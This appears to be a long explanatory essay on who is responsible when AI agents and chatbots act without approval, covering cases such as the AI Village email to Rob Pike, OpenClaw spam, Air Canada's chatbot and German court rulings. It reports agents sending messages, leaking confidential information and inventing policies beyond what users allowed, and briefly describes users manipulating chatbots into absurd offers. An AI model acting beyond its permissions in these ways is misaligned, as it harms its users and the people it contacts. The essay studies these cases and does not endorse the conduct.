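On Christmas Day 2025, Rob Pike, co-creator of the programming language Go, received an email thanking him for his work from an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The agent was one of several in AI Village, a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, and its instructions for the day were to "do random acts of kindness". Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, reconstructed the steps from the project's published logs. The agent found Pike's address in a record of his past code, typed the message in Gmail over several sessions and clicked "send". It had already written to the creators of two other programming languages that morning.

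The email was polite, but Pike was furious. He objected to AI companies' use of money and natural resources, and to being thanked by one of their "vile machines". Others complained too. According to an AI Village summary quoted in It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*, the agents had taken the goal to mean sending hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers.

Willison blamed Sage for letting agents email strangers without human review. Sage had reason to know the risk, because weeks earlier it had published an article about its agents sending about 300 emails, most containing errors or fabrications, to charities and games journalists. Most of the addresses were also made up, which limited the damage. Adam Binksmith, the project's co-creator, replied that Sage had now told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email and "probably should have made this prompt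 change sooner". He added that the emails had probably wasted very little of anyone's time. In the reply, as Willison quotes it, Binksmith admits a mistake but doesn't apologize. Gizmodo called the reply "breezy".

Some of the anger went to Anthropic because the email was signed "Claude Opus 4.5". Anthropic had built the model but had no part in the experiment, so Willison thought the signature was a bad design choice.

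In another case, the user and the maker blamed each other. The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave OpenClaw access to his iMessage account. It sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts. Boyd called the software "half-baked" and said it had been released far too early. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, disputed that and said it was for technically skilled people who understood the risks. He attributed most security breaches to users not reading the guidelines.

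Boyd is a software engineer, so he seems to fit Steinberger's description of the intended user. Someone can also understand that software is risky without being able to predict that it will text everyone they know. However, Boyd chose to connect the account, and the people who got the spam had no say in that decision.

In November 2025, Sridhar Vembu of the software company Zoho received an email from a founder who wanted to sell him their startup. The email named another interested buyer and the price on offer. NDTV reported that a second email then came from the founder's "browser AI agent", which apologised for disclosing confidential information and added, "it was my fault as the AI agent". Business Today's *'It was my fault'* (2025) quoted a commenter who called an AI that apologises before its user does "a governance red flag". Vembu didn't name the founder, and the reports don't establish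 whether the founder had read either email before it was sent.

A user can also object to a message that offends nobody. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1674* (2026), an assistant called Instinct sent a harmless email from the account of the investor Katie Jacobs Stanton without asking her. She said this broke her trust, and she disconnected the assistant from her email. The company behind Instinct said it had made changes to prevent some actions. The database lists Stanton as both a deployer of the assistant and someone harmed by it.

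All these cases became public because somebody was annoyed enough to post about them, and programmers and investors are more likely than most people to get press coverage when they post. These cases show what kinds of blame occur, but not how common each kind is.

### Publishing what an AI wrote

*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how much people blame someone who publishes harmful text written by an AI. The experiment surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore in mid-2023. Participants read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and publishes it. In some versions, Robin wrote the post without AI, using information from the internet. In others, Robin used a standard language model such as ChatGPT, or a personalised one further trained on Robin's earlier writing.

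The post was full of either useful information or disinformation that could harm many people. Participants who read about the useful post rated how much credit Robin deserved, from 0 (none) to 100 (all of it). Those who read about the harmful post rated how much blame Robin deserved on the same scale.

The table shows how much higher Robin's rating was with the personalised model than with the standard one.

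| Country | Change in credit for a useful post | Change in blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | +14 | +2 |
| United States | +18 | −3 |
| Singapore | +18 | +4 |
| China | +5 | +5 |

Personalising the model clearly raised credit in three of the four countries. In the fourth, China, the rise could have been due to chance. Blame changed little in any country. Only the change in China was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for participants' experience with language models and attitudes to technology.

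Earp and colleagues had predicted this difference. Credit depends on effort and skill, and a model trained on Robin's writing reflects some of Robin's past effort. Carelessness is enough for blame, and Robin skimmed the post in every version. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility."

Using an AI did not reliably reduce Robin's blame in any country where the researchers could make the comparison. It made no significant difference in the United States or China, but British participants blamed Robin *more* for using an AI than for writing the post by hand, by 11 points with the standard model and 13 with the personalised one. Earp and colleagues had not expected the British result and couldn't explain it. Perhaps some people blamed Robin both for copying from a chatbot and for not checking the post. A programming error prevented the same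 comparison in Singapore.

Participants in the experiment rated only Robin, so it doesn't show how they would have divided blame among Robin, the model and the company behind it. They might have blamed the model and the company heavily too, as Carro and Lagnado's participants did when they could rate everyone. The harm in the experiment was disinformation for a wide audience, and people may judge an insult to one person differently.

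Older research suggests that people may blame the sender of a message less when an AI is involved. *AI as a Moral Crumple Zone* (Jess Hohenstein and Malte Jung, 2020) studied "smart replies", the short answers a messaging app suggests and users can tap to send. Participants chatted with or without these suggestions, and the researchers arranged for some conversations to go well and others badly. When a conversation went badly and the app had suggested replies, participants assigned some responsibility to the AI and less to the other person.

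Hohenstein and Jung's title reverses the usual meaning of "moral crumple zone". Madeleine Elish introduced the term for a human who takes the blame for a system they barely control, such as a pilot whose automated aircraft fails. In this study, the AI draws blame away from the human. Hohenstein and Jung suggest that participants saw the AI as pushing the other person towards certain replies, even though that person could have ignored them.

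The two results are compatible. Hohenstein and Jung's participants could blame the AI, and may have wanted to excuse the person they were talking to. Earp and colleagues' participants judged a stranger whose carelessness was part of the story. Smart replies in 2020 were also only a few words long. Someone who taps "Sounds good!" has less to check than someone who publishes a whole article, but can read all of it at a glance.

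### One insulting email in three versions

A client, Mr Okafor, emails a designer named Dana to ask why his logo is late, and her AI agent replies, "It would be finished if you could stick to a decision for longer than an afternoon." This example is invented because well-documented cases of AI agents sending ordinary business insults are hard to find. When Claude gained the ability to send Gmail messages without approval, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Gains Autonomous Gmail Email Sending, Raising Potential Risks* (2026) mentioned inappropriate email as a risk but reported no actual incident. The set-up is realistic, though. *Agentic Email* (2026) describes people whose agents read all their mail, draft some replies for approval and send others without it.

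**Dana approved the text.** If she read the sentence and left it in, she insulted Okafor on purpose, and under the Path Model her blame depends on her reasons. It hardly matters who thought of the wording. If she only skimmed it, the insult was unintentional, but she had a duty to read an email going out in her name and could easily have done so. Earp and colleagues' findings support this fairly directly, since Robin also skimmed a text and was not reliably blamed less for using an AI. Hohenstein and Jung's findings suggest that Okafor might still excuse her a little if he knew about the AI's suggestion. How much people would blame the AI's developer in this version is untested.

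**Dana gave a general instruction.** She told the agent to "answer Okafor and say it'll be Friday", and the agent sent the reply without showing it to her. Like the manager with the late delivery, she didn't intend the insult and could only have prevented it in advance. The deployer could have built in a check for insults, and the developer could have trained the model better.

The bank-hacking studies support part of this, because participants blamed Brown much less when he made a harmless request than when he ordered the crime. But someone who asks for money has little reason to expect a bank to be hacked, whereas a badly judged tone is an ordinary risk of letting someone else write your messages. Dana's insult was therefore easier to foresee, though it was also far less serious. None of these experiments tested whether people blame a user more for having turned approvals off.

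**The agent wrote unprompted.** Dana had connected it only to sort her inbox, but it answered Okafor. Under the Path Model, almost the only question left about her is how she set the agent up. If she knew that it could send email and left it that way, she had some ability to prevent the insult. If the product allowed sending by default and didn't make this clear, the deployer had most of that ability. Stanton's case is similar, and she treated the product as the problem.

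No experiment has tested this version directly. The closest evidence is the bank-hacking story in which Brown made no request. Participants still gave him a fair amount of blame, so Dana might get more blame than the model would justify. The Rathbun case falls between the second and third versions, because the operator never asked for an attack but had told the agent to answer comments without checking first.

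### The name on the message

Okafor receives the same email in all three versions, sent from Dana's address with her name at the bottom. He can't see her instructions, her settings or the agent's logs, so he will conclude from the header that Dana sent it before he considers anyone else. He will probably also assume that she meant it, since people normally choose the words they send. Both points are inferences from the Path Model and from what he can see, not experimental results.

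The AI Village email is another example of this habit. It was signed "Claude Opus 4.5", and some readers blamed the company that makes Claude. The email also identified Sage indirectly, through a link to its project, but a link is easier to overlook than a signature.

Telling Okafor that an AI wrote the email could lead him to blame Dana less for meaning the insult but more for not checking the email. The evidence is mixed. When an AI was visibly involved, Hohenstein and Jung found that people held the human less responsible, while Earp and colleagues' British participants blamed Robin more. A later study by Hohenstein, Jung and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), found that people thought worse of conversation partners whom they suspected of using AI-suggested replies. But suspecting AI use is different from being told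 about it, and none of these studies tested a disclosure notice on an insulting email.

The incidents suggest that knowing an AI wrote something can change what upsets people about it. The email to Pike prominently stated that he was dealing with an AI system, and the use of AI was a large part of what angered him. Shambaugh wrote that because he had already identified the author as an AI agent, he understood that the rant did not come from an obsessive person who might want to hurt him.

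When Dana discloses the AI probably matters too. A notice in the original email lets Okafor take the wording less personally from the start. If Dana mentions the AI only after he complains, he may take it as an excuse. And if the apology comes in the agent's name, as it did for Vembu, Dana still hasn't apologised.

### When the message is defamatory

Shambaugh calls the attack on him defamatory. In English-speaking legal systems, defamation generally requires a false statement that damages someone's reputation and reaches at least one other person. The insult to Okafor wouldn't qualify, because only he read it and it is closer to a jibe than a factual claim, but a public post with invented details might.

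Stanford HAI's *When Artificial Agents Lie, Defame, and Defraud, Who Is to Blame?* (2021) anticipated something like the Rathbun case. In its example, an agent overhears its owner complaining about a coworker and posts damaging lies about the coworker on Twitter. The coworker might sue the owner, who authorised the agent to post, and the owner might blame the manufacturer for a dangerous design. The essay notes that defamation law tends to presuppose some degree of intention, which an AI may not have, and suggests that vicarious liability could help, with the agent treated like an employee. It also leaves open treating the agent itself somewhat like a corporation or a dangerous animal, perhaps with compulsory insurance.

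Vicarious liability would make an operator responsible even if they say they never read the post. But it would not help a victim who can't find the operator, and people can set up an OpenClaw agent on their own computer without proving who they are.

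## Who must keep a promise that a chatbot made without approval?

A customer who gets a promise from a company's chatbot knows whom to complain to, unlike the victim of an anonymous agent. The dispute is over whether the promise binds the company. A similar dispute can arise when a private person's AI agent accepts something the person didn't want. Judges have begun to decide cases about companies' chatbots. The closest American rules for private people's agents are statutes from around 2000, whose drafters had much simpler programs in mind.

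### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline did not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought tickets there and back, applied for the reduced rate within a week and then spent months exchanging emails with the airline. An employee eventually admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed out the link.

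Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's small-claims tribunal, the Civil Resolution Tribunal, and won. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement carelessly, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers accepted all of this, including that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

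Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". Later accounts often attribute this argument to the airline, but it is Rivers's interpretation. He answered that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot. The link did not help the airline either, because Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the site was more reliable than another.

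Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees. (He seems to have made two ten-dollar slips in adding up the fares, both to Moffatt's disadvantage.)

The decision is famous but carries limited weight. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, told other law scholars that it was a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, and Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls it an incremental step from existing liability for pre-programmed tools. Air Canada also argued its case badly. It gave no information about how the chatbot worked, and it relied on contract terms without producing them. A company with a clear, visible term saying that its chatbot cannot change fares might do better. Rivers also found the airline careless without explaining what sufficient care would have required.

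He ordered Air Canada to compensate Moffatt for misleading information, not to keep the chatbot's promise, though the sum roughly matched the discount that the chatbot had described. The difference matters in other cases, because compensation for a misleading statement generally covers what someone lost by relying on it, while a contract entitles them to what they were promised. A customer who hears that a car costs one dollar, and does nothing about it, has lost nothing, so they would need a contract to get the car at that price.

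### Actual and apparent authority

A company makes contracts through people authorized to act for it, so lawyers who want to enforce a chatbot's promise often turn to agency law. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) begins with the definition of agency in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American case law that judges often follow. Under that definition, one person (the agent) acts by consent for another (the principal), under the principal's control and with the power to change the principal's legal position.

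A carpet shop with a human sales clerk shows how this works. A court would ask roughly the following questions about a discount.

1. **Did the owner allow it?** If she told the clerk that he could take 10% off and he does, he has *actual authority* and she must honour the price.
2. **If not, what did she lead customers to believe?** Suppose he offers 30%. She has put him behind the counter, given him a badge and let him quote prices.
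3. **Did the customer believe that he could offer 30%, and was that reasonable?** It probably was if shops like this one often hold sales. It would be much harder to believe in 95%.
4. **Did the belief come from the owner's conduct?** The clerk's own boast that he can agree to anything is not enough.

If the answers favour the customer, the clerk had *apparent authority*. The owner must honour the sale even though she never approved it, and she may be able to recover her loss from the clerk.

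Hinojosa, in *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, applies the same reasoning to chatbots. A chatbot's actual authority comes from the scripts and limits the company gives it, and its apparent authority comes from the company's logo and its official customer-service role. Customers cannot tell which promises the company approved, while the company chose the chatbot and can monitor it. Hinojosa therefore wants companies to bear the cost of unapproved promises, even if they post a standard disclaimer. Otherwise, she argues, they could save money on staff and leave customers to pay for the chatbot's mistakes.

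Her position on disclaimers is right for small print that nobody reads, but less convincing for a notice above the chat box that only staff can agree prices. That notice is also the company's own conduct towards its customers, and anyone who has read it would find it hard to claim to have thought the chatbot could set a price.

### One dollar, 80% off and a used BMW

In December 2023, technology entrepreneur Chris Bakke told the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California, to agree with anything the customer said and to end every answer with "and that's a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies". He then asked for a new Chevrolet Tahoe, a large SUV, and said his budget was one dollar. The chatbot agreed and added the phrase he had supplied. Bakke posted the exchange online. The dealership took the chatbot down and did not sell him the car.

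His claim would have failed at steps 3 and 4. Nobody could reasonably believe that a dealer had let its chatbot sell a new SUV for a dollar, and the words "legally binding" came from Bakke. Ordinary contract law leads to the same result, because a statement counts as an offer only if a reasonable person would take it seriously. In 1999, an American judge rejected a man's claim to a fighter jet that Pepsi had jokingly offered in a television commercial.

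Hinojosa describes a closer case. In February 2026, the owner of a small British business reported that a customer had spent an hour persuading its chatbot to create a discount and then raise it to 80%. The chatbot produced a coupon code, but the checkout rejected it. The customer placed an order worth over £8,000 anyway, paid a deposit and typed the code into the comments. The owner refunded the deposit and cancelled the order. A customer who got 15% off in the first minute would have had a decent argument, but this one had to keep pushing and then saw the checkout reject the code before ordering. Hinojosa concedes that the customer's behaviour makes the case easier to resolve.

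A customer can't be expected to spot the error when the price is plausible. In 2026, Zack Giacomelli asked a BMW dealership in Toronto about selling back his 2021 X3, and a chatbot called Quinn offered him C$27,162.79 by text message. The chatbot had confused the amount left on his car loan with the purchase price, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026). An employee called to withdraw the offer. Carscoops reported that Giacomelli hadn't known he was dealing with an AI.

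The legal question is whether Quinn had accepted the offer. UCDA, an association of car dealers, says that he asked for a higher price and that, in its opinion, no enforceable contract existed. A counteroffer normally ends the original offer. But Carscoops says the two sides had agreed, and Canadian Auto Dealer says Quinn had booked an appointment to complete the sale. No court had to decide the question, because the dealership reinstated the offer after being contacted by the broadcaster CBC.

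In an American case the roles were reversed, with the customer making a counteroffer and the chatbot accepting it. KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise* reports that Robert Brown turned down a warranty company's first offer and asked for the maximum payout of $3,000 instead. The chatbot replied that the company would "proceed with the payout option". Brown also says that his contract already allowed cash payouts. On those facts, his claim looks stronger than Giacomelli's.

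Some companies honour the mistaken price. Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive whose AI tools quoted customers the wrong prices, and who charged them those prices anyway.

A chatbot can also invent a rule that customers don't want. In April 2025, users of the AI code editor Cursor found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. When one of them wrote to customer support, a chatbot called "Sam" replied that a new policy limited each subscription to one device. No such policy existed. Users complained on Reddit, and some said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, apologised, said the user had received a refund, and promised to label AI-written replies. A company can't normally change a contract by announcing a rule it never adopted, so enforcement was hardly an issue, but Cursor still lost customers. As with the email signed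 by Dana's agent, people had assumed from the name at the bottom that a person wrote the message.

### German courts and the company's own words

German judges have reached similar results without agency law. In one case, the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, a cosmetic medicine business run by two doctors known as "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick". Its chatbot had falsely told a visitor that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and had given them two other specialist titles that don't exist. The company disabled the chatbot after the complaint, then added an instruction and a keyword filter to prevent such answers.

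Aesthetify said that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human had decided its answers. An outside firm had built it using only accurate website texts. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against the company on 12 May 2026. The judges considered the chatbot a technical tool that Aesthetify used to talk to patients and could sufficiently control, and they took the quick repair as proof of that control. They also held that the company would be liable even under the more lenient rules it had invoked, because patients would obviously ask about the doctors' qualifications and the company could have added the filter before launch.

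An easy fix does not always show that a company could have foreseen the problem, because anyone can block a particular false answer after seeing it. The court's reasoning works well for a question as predictable as this one, but it would be harsh if applied to every strange sentence a chatbot might produce. The judges did not decide whether a company is responsible for false statements that a user provokes with loaded questions, which is roughly what Bakke did.

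On 28 May 2026, the Regional Court of Munich I ruled on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. When someone searched for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam", which Google itself suggested, the summary began with "Yes" and described subscription traps and frequent name changes. Google's AI had confused the publisher with other companies, a connection that none of the linked pages made.

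Search engines in Germany are normally liable for other people's content only after somebody has pointed out an obvious violation. In LG München I (2026), the judges refused to extend that protection to Google's AI summaries, which they considered Google's own statements. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. The AI had organised the material in its own words and added claims that appeared in none of the sources. Google could also compare a summary with its sources. Finally, people can use the internet without AI summaries but could hardly find anything without search engines.

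Google replied that sensible users know they have to check AI answers. The judges said someone who publishes a false statement remains liable for it even if readers could disprove it with further research. They added that a summary would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The Hamm judges similarly asked, in effect, why Aesthetify would have installed a chatbot if it thought customers distrusted chatbots.

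The Munich case concerned false statements, not promises. The court ordered Google to stop repeating most of the statements, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. Under the rule it applied, the court could issue this order without finding Google at fault.

Neither ruling was final when lawyers reported on them in the summer of 2026. So (2026), in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*, reported that Google was set to appeal, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) noted that the Hamm judgment could be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) reports that a Berlin court decided another case on AI search days after the Munich one, and the law firm SKW Schwarz says the two courts took different approaches. Still, Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm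 Speaks?*, sees the German decisions converging from separate branches of law, and DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) finds the Hamm ruling consistent with Moffatt's case.

### What the public expects

Most people seem to agree with these judges. YouGov surveyed more than 18,000 people in 17 countries and territories and found that 71% thought companies should generally be held responsible when their chatbots give incorrect information. The figure was 81% in Britain, 74% in the United States and 57% in France. YouGov's report is undated but appears to be from 2024, because it describes an incident much like Moffatt's as recent. People have used chatbots much more since then, and their views may have changed.

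The low French figure is partly explained by the fact that French respondents were less inclined to hold companies responsible in general. Only 67% of them would hold a company responsible for wrong information on its website, compared with 88% in Britain. The figure for chatbots was ten points lower than the figure for websites in France and seven points lower in Britain. Across all the markets, 79% would hold companies responsible for their websites and 76% for mistakes by human customer-service staff. People are therefore only slightly less likely to hold a company responsible when the mistake is made by a chatbot.

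YouGov also asked who was most to blame, and 54% chose the company using the chatbot, 26% the chatbot's developer and 3% the customer. That matches the Hamm case, where hiring an outside firm to build the chatbot did not protect Aesthetify. But YouGov asked about incorrect information in general, so the survey does not show that 71% of people would make a dealer sell an SUV for a dollar.

### Can a program be an agent in law?

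The security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders think the law should treat an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) summarises their essay on the Munich ruling, in which they argue that a company would be liable for mistakes in its summaries if it hired people to write them, and should not be better off for using software. Hinojosa believes that existing law allows this without anyone having to recognise the chatbot as a person.

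Taken literally, though, agency law requires two persons. The Restatement's commentary says that a computer program cannot be an agent and treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. The position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* gives practical reasons why comparing programs to human agents fails. A program can't agree to anything, own property or lose a licence. Human agents behave well partly because they fear being sued or losing their reputation, and programs don't have these fears. It is also unclear who the principal is, because several companies shape the program's behaviour along with the user.

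The paper considers a possible fix: treating the AI as a subagent, an assistant to whom the main agent delegates work. In its example, a fictitious literary agency, LitAI, uses an AI to pitch a new author's book to publishers. LitAI would be the author's agent and the AI its subagent. But a subagent must be personally liable to the author and put the author's interests above LitAI's, and the AI can't meet either requirement. The paper concludes that the only plausible arrangement is for LitAI itself to be the agent, with full responsibility for whatever its AI does.

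Desai and Riedl also reject applying agency law directly to AI agents, but they use it as a list of problems for engineers to solve. They argue that much of the solution lies in the interfaces through which programs send requests to each other. If a company's server can refuse an unauthorised request, the company doesn't have to rely on the threat of punishment to deter a program. The British shop had a similar safeguard, since its checkout did not accept the 80% discount that its chatbot had invented.

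Most of these objections concern the relationship between the principal and the agent. Apparent authority protects outsiders, such as customers, and depends on what the company did and what the customer reasonably believed. A chatbot's inability to be loyal affects neither. So the analogy works fairly well for a customer seeking to enforce a promise. It works badly for a company that wants its money back, because the company can sue a clerk who ignored instructions but not a chatbot. The company can only turn to its supplier, if their contract allows it.

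The judges in Canada and Germany treated the chatbot as a tool, which avoids the question of legal personhood. But this approach makes every output the company's own, even an absurd one, so courts need another rule to release the company from a promise to sell a car for one dollar. Agency law already includes such a limit, because the customer must reasonably believe that the chatbot had authority to make the promise.

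### When a user's own agent makes the commitment

It isn't always obvious whose agent is acting. *Agents Aren't Agents* gives the example of a traveller who tells an airline's AI agent to book a flight for under $300. The agent seems to work for the traveller, but it belongs to the airline, and the traveller is at best an outsider dealing with it. This changes when people use their own agents to deal with sellers, landlords or other people's agents.

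The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted, covers contracts made by software. It defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing what it does. The program doesn't have to be an agent in the legal sense. Under section 14, an electronic agent can form a contract with a human, or with another electronic agent even if no human knew about it or saw the terms. The drafters' comments call such a program a tool and make the person who uses it generally responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw that AI might one day make these programs autonomous, and left it to the courts to adapt.

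The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 is narrower. It prevents people from escaping a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, provided that the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". But the Act does not specify when an action is attributable to the user, which is the main question if an agent has gone beyond its instructions.

Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also covers mistakes. Suppose someone wants 10 light bulbs but types 100 by accident, and the shop's automated system never gives her a chance to correct the order. She can cancel if she tells the shop promptly, follows reasonable instructions for returning the bulbs, and hasn't used or benefited from them. The shop can't remove this right in its terms.

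By its wording, this rule protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, but not one whose own agent makes the error. Section 10 leaves those errors to the ordinary law of mistake, which is stricter. In the United States, if only one side was mistaken, that side can usually escape the contract only if the mistake was serious and they hadn't taken on the risk of it. Usually, the other side must also have caused the mistake or had reason to know about it, or enforcing the contract must be grossly unfair. If both sides used programs, a court may also have to decide whose knowledge counts, as judges in Singapore did in *Quoine v. B2C2*, a dispute over cryptocurrency trades.

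The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, addressed surprising behaviour more directly in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. A model law has no force until a country enacts it.

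This rule gives sensible results in the earlier cases. The Chevrolet dealer could not have expected to sell an SUV for a dollar, and Bakke knew it, so the dealer would not have to honor the deal. Air Canada may not have expected its chatbot to invent a refund either, but Moffatt could not have known that, so the airline would have to keep the promise.

### An agent told to "find a flat"

Lena is moving to Denver. She gives her AI agent access to her email, electronic signature and bank card, and tells it to "find a flat". She expects a list of options. The agent finds a suitable place, tells the landlord that Lena will take it, signs a 12-month lease in her name and pays the deposit. This example is invented to show how the general rules would apply.

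Lena probably gave no actual authority for this. "Find" ordinarily means "look for", and a human helper given the same instruction would be expected to come back with options. But if she had turned on a setting that let the agent complete bookings without asking, the landlord might say that she had authorised more than her words suggest.

The landlord sees an email from Lena's address and a lease with her signature, so he thinks he is dealing with Lena herself. Apparent authority doesn't quite describe that belief. He would more likely argue that the agent was her tool and its signature was therefore hers. She supplied the signature and the card, and nothing about the lease looked odd, since a year is a normal term and the rent is the market rent. She would struggle to show that he should have noticed a mistake.

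Small changes to what he knew could make a large difference.

| What the landlord saw | Lena's chance of getting out |
|---|---|
| Ordinary messages from her account, with no mention of an AI | Poor, because he had no reason to suspect a mistake |
| A note that an AI assistant was helping her search | Better, because he could have asked whether it was allowed to sign |
| A message that she wanted to visit flats before deciding | Good, because signing contradicted what she had told him |
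| An offer of ten times the rent he had asked for | Good, because he had reason to know that something had gone wrong |

In the first row, Lena may owe rent on a flat she has never seen, though she doesn't seem to have behaved very badly. Her instruction was vague, but these products are sold to handle vague instructions. The deployer could have made the agent ask before signing anything that lasts a year. Despite that failure, the landlord, who turned other tenants away, can hold her to the lease. She would have to claim the money back from the deployer, and *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that providers often use their terms of service to cap what they owe and keep disputes out of court. So she could end up paying for a mistake that was mostly the deployer's fault.

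## Who bears the loss when an AI invests or spends money badly?

When an AI agent loses a user's money on investments, the account balance alone doesn't show what went wrong. Suppose Marcus lets an agent invest $10,000 for him, and some months later the account holds $7,000. The market may have fallen, the agent may have ignored his instructions, its software may have had a fault, or somebody may have deceived it. Marcus has lost $3,000 in every case, but who is to blame depends on which of these happened.

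### One loss with four causes

| Cause | What happened | How much of the $3,000 a fault explains | Who is most likely at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The market fell | Marcus chose a fund of company shares, and it dropped 30% | None | Nobody, if he understood the risk and could afford it |
| The agent ignored a limit | He told it to sell everything if the account fell to $9,000, and it didn't | About $2,000 | The deployer, and perhaps the developer |
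| The software had a fault | He wanted half his money in shares and half in cash. A bug put all of it in shares, which fell 30% | $1,500 | Whoever wrote the code or failed to test it |
| Someone deceived the agent | A fake invoice persuaded it to send $3,000 to a fraudster | All of it | The fraudster, then anyone who left out an obvious check |

The third column matters if Marcus wants compensation, because a party normally owes compensation only for harm its fault caused. If the agent had obeyed his limit, he would still have lost about $1,000. Without the bug, half his money would have been in shares, and he would still have lost $1,500. If the shares had risen by 30%, the same bug would have earned him an extra $1,500, and he would probably never have complained.

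Someone may be at fault for exposing Marcus to a falling market, even though nobody is at fault for the fall itself. If he had told the agent that he needed the money for university fees in six months, putting all of it in shares was bad advice even if the shares went up. The wording of his instructions also matters. A user who typed "sell at $9,000" can show that the agent ignored a limit, which is hard to show if the instruction was only "be careful".

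To tell the four cases apart, Marcus needs the record of what the agent did and why. The company usually holds that record, and it benefits if people accept the first explanation.

### What an automated adviser owes its client

In the United States, a company paid to give investment advice generally owes its clients a fiduciary duty under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates securities markets, divides this into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires the adviser to give advice in the client's best interest, based on a reasonable understanding of the client's finances and goals. The duty of loyalty requires the adviser not to put its own interests ahead of the client's, and to disclose conflicts of interest.

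The same duties apply to "robo-advisers", which use software to choose and manage a client's investments. In 2017, SEC staff advised these firms to explain the limits of their algorithms, ask clients enough questions to give suitable advice, and test their code. Marcus has a good claim if the adviser never asked when he would need the money, but he has none if he was well informed and the market fell, because these duties don't guarantee a profit.

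A general-purpose agent may fall outside these rules. If Marcus names a fund and the agent buys it, the agent has carried out an order and arguably given no advice. If he asks the agent what to buy, the company behind it looks more like an adviser, though the company may argue that it offers general software to everyone.

AXA Rosenberg used a computer model to choose investments for its clients. In 2007, a coding error disabled part of the model that was supposed to control risk. An employee found the error in 2009, but a senior figure told colleagues to keep quiet about it, and the company blamed the poor results on market volatility. The error affected more than 600 client portfolios and cost them about $217 million. In an SEC case in 2011, the company agreed to repay that sum and to pay a $25 million penalty.

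The company deserves more blame for choosing to hide the bug for months than for the bug itself, since even a careful firm can miss an error in complex software. Without the employee's discovery, the clients would have had little chance of learning that volatility was the wrong explanation.

Smaller clients may get less compensation. Wealthfront, a robo-adviser, told clients it would watch all their accounts for "wash sales", in which an investor sells something at a loss and buys it back so soon that the tax benefit is lost. It didn't, and wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts in its tax-saving programme. In 2018, Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty, which did not compensate its clients.

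### The investor who let K1 trade

*Tyndaris v. VWM* could have been the first English judgment on losses from an AI-run investment. In 2017, the Hong Kong businessman Samathur Li Kin-kan agreed to let the investment firm Tyndaris trade for him using a computer system called K1. K1 was supposed to read news and social media, predict movements in American share prices and send orders to a broker. It lost more than $20 million on one day in February 2018.

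Tyndaris sued first, although people often describe the case as an investor suing over a robot's mistake. Tyndaris wanted about $3 million in unpaid fees from Li's company, VWM. VWM counterclaimed for about $23 million and accused Tyndaris of exaggerating what K1 could do, which Tyndaris denied. The two sides reportedly settled before trial, so no judge decided who should bear the loss.

VWM had to prove that people at Tyndaris had misdescribed K1 and that the description persuaded Li to invest. It didn't have to prove that K1 was at fault for a particular trade, which would have been hard with a system that adjusts its own strategy. Moffatt's claim against Air Canada also rested on a misleading statement, although a chatbot made that one and a salesman allegedly made the one to Li. A seller who had described K1 accurately, including its risk of large losses, would have been much safer.

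### Quoine v. B2C2: what did the programmer know?

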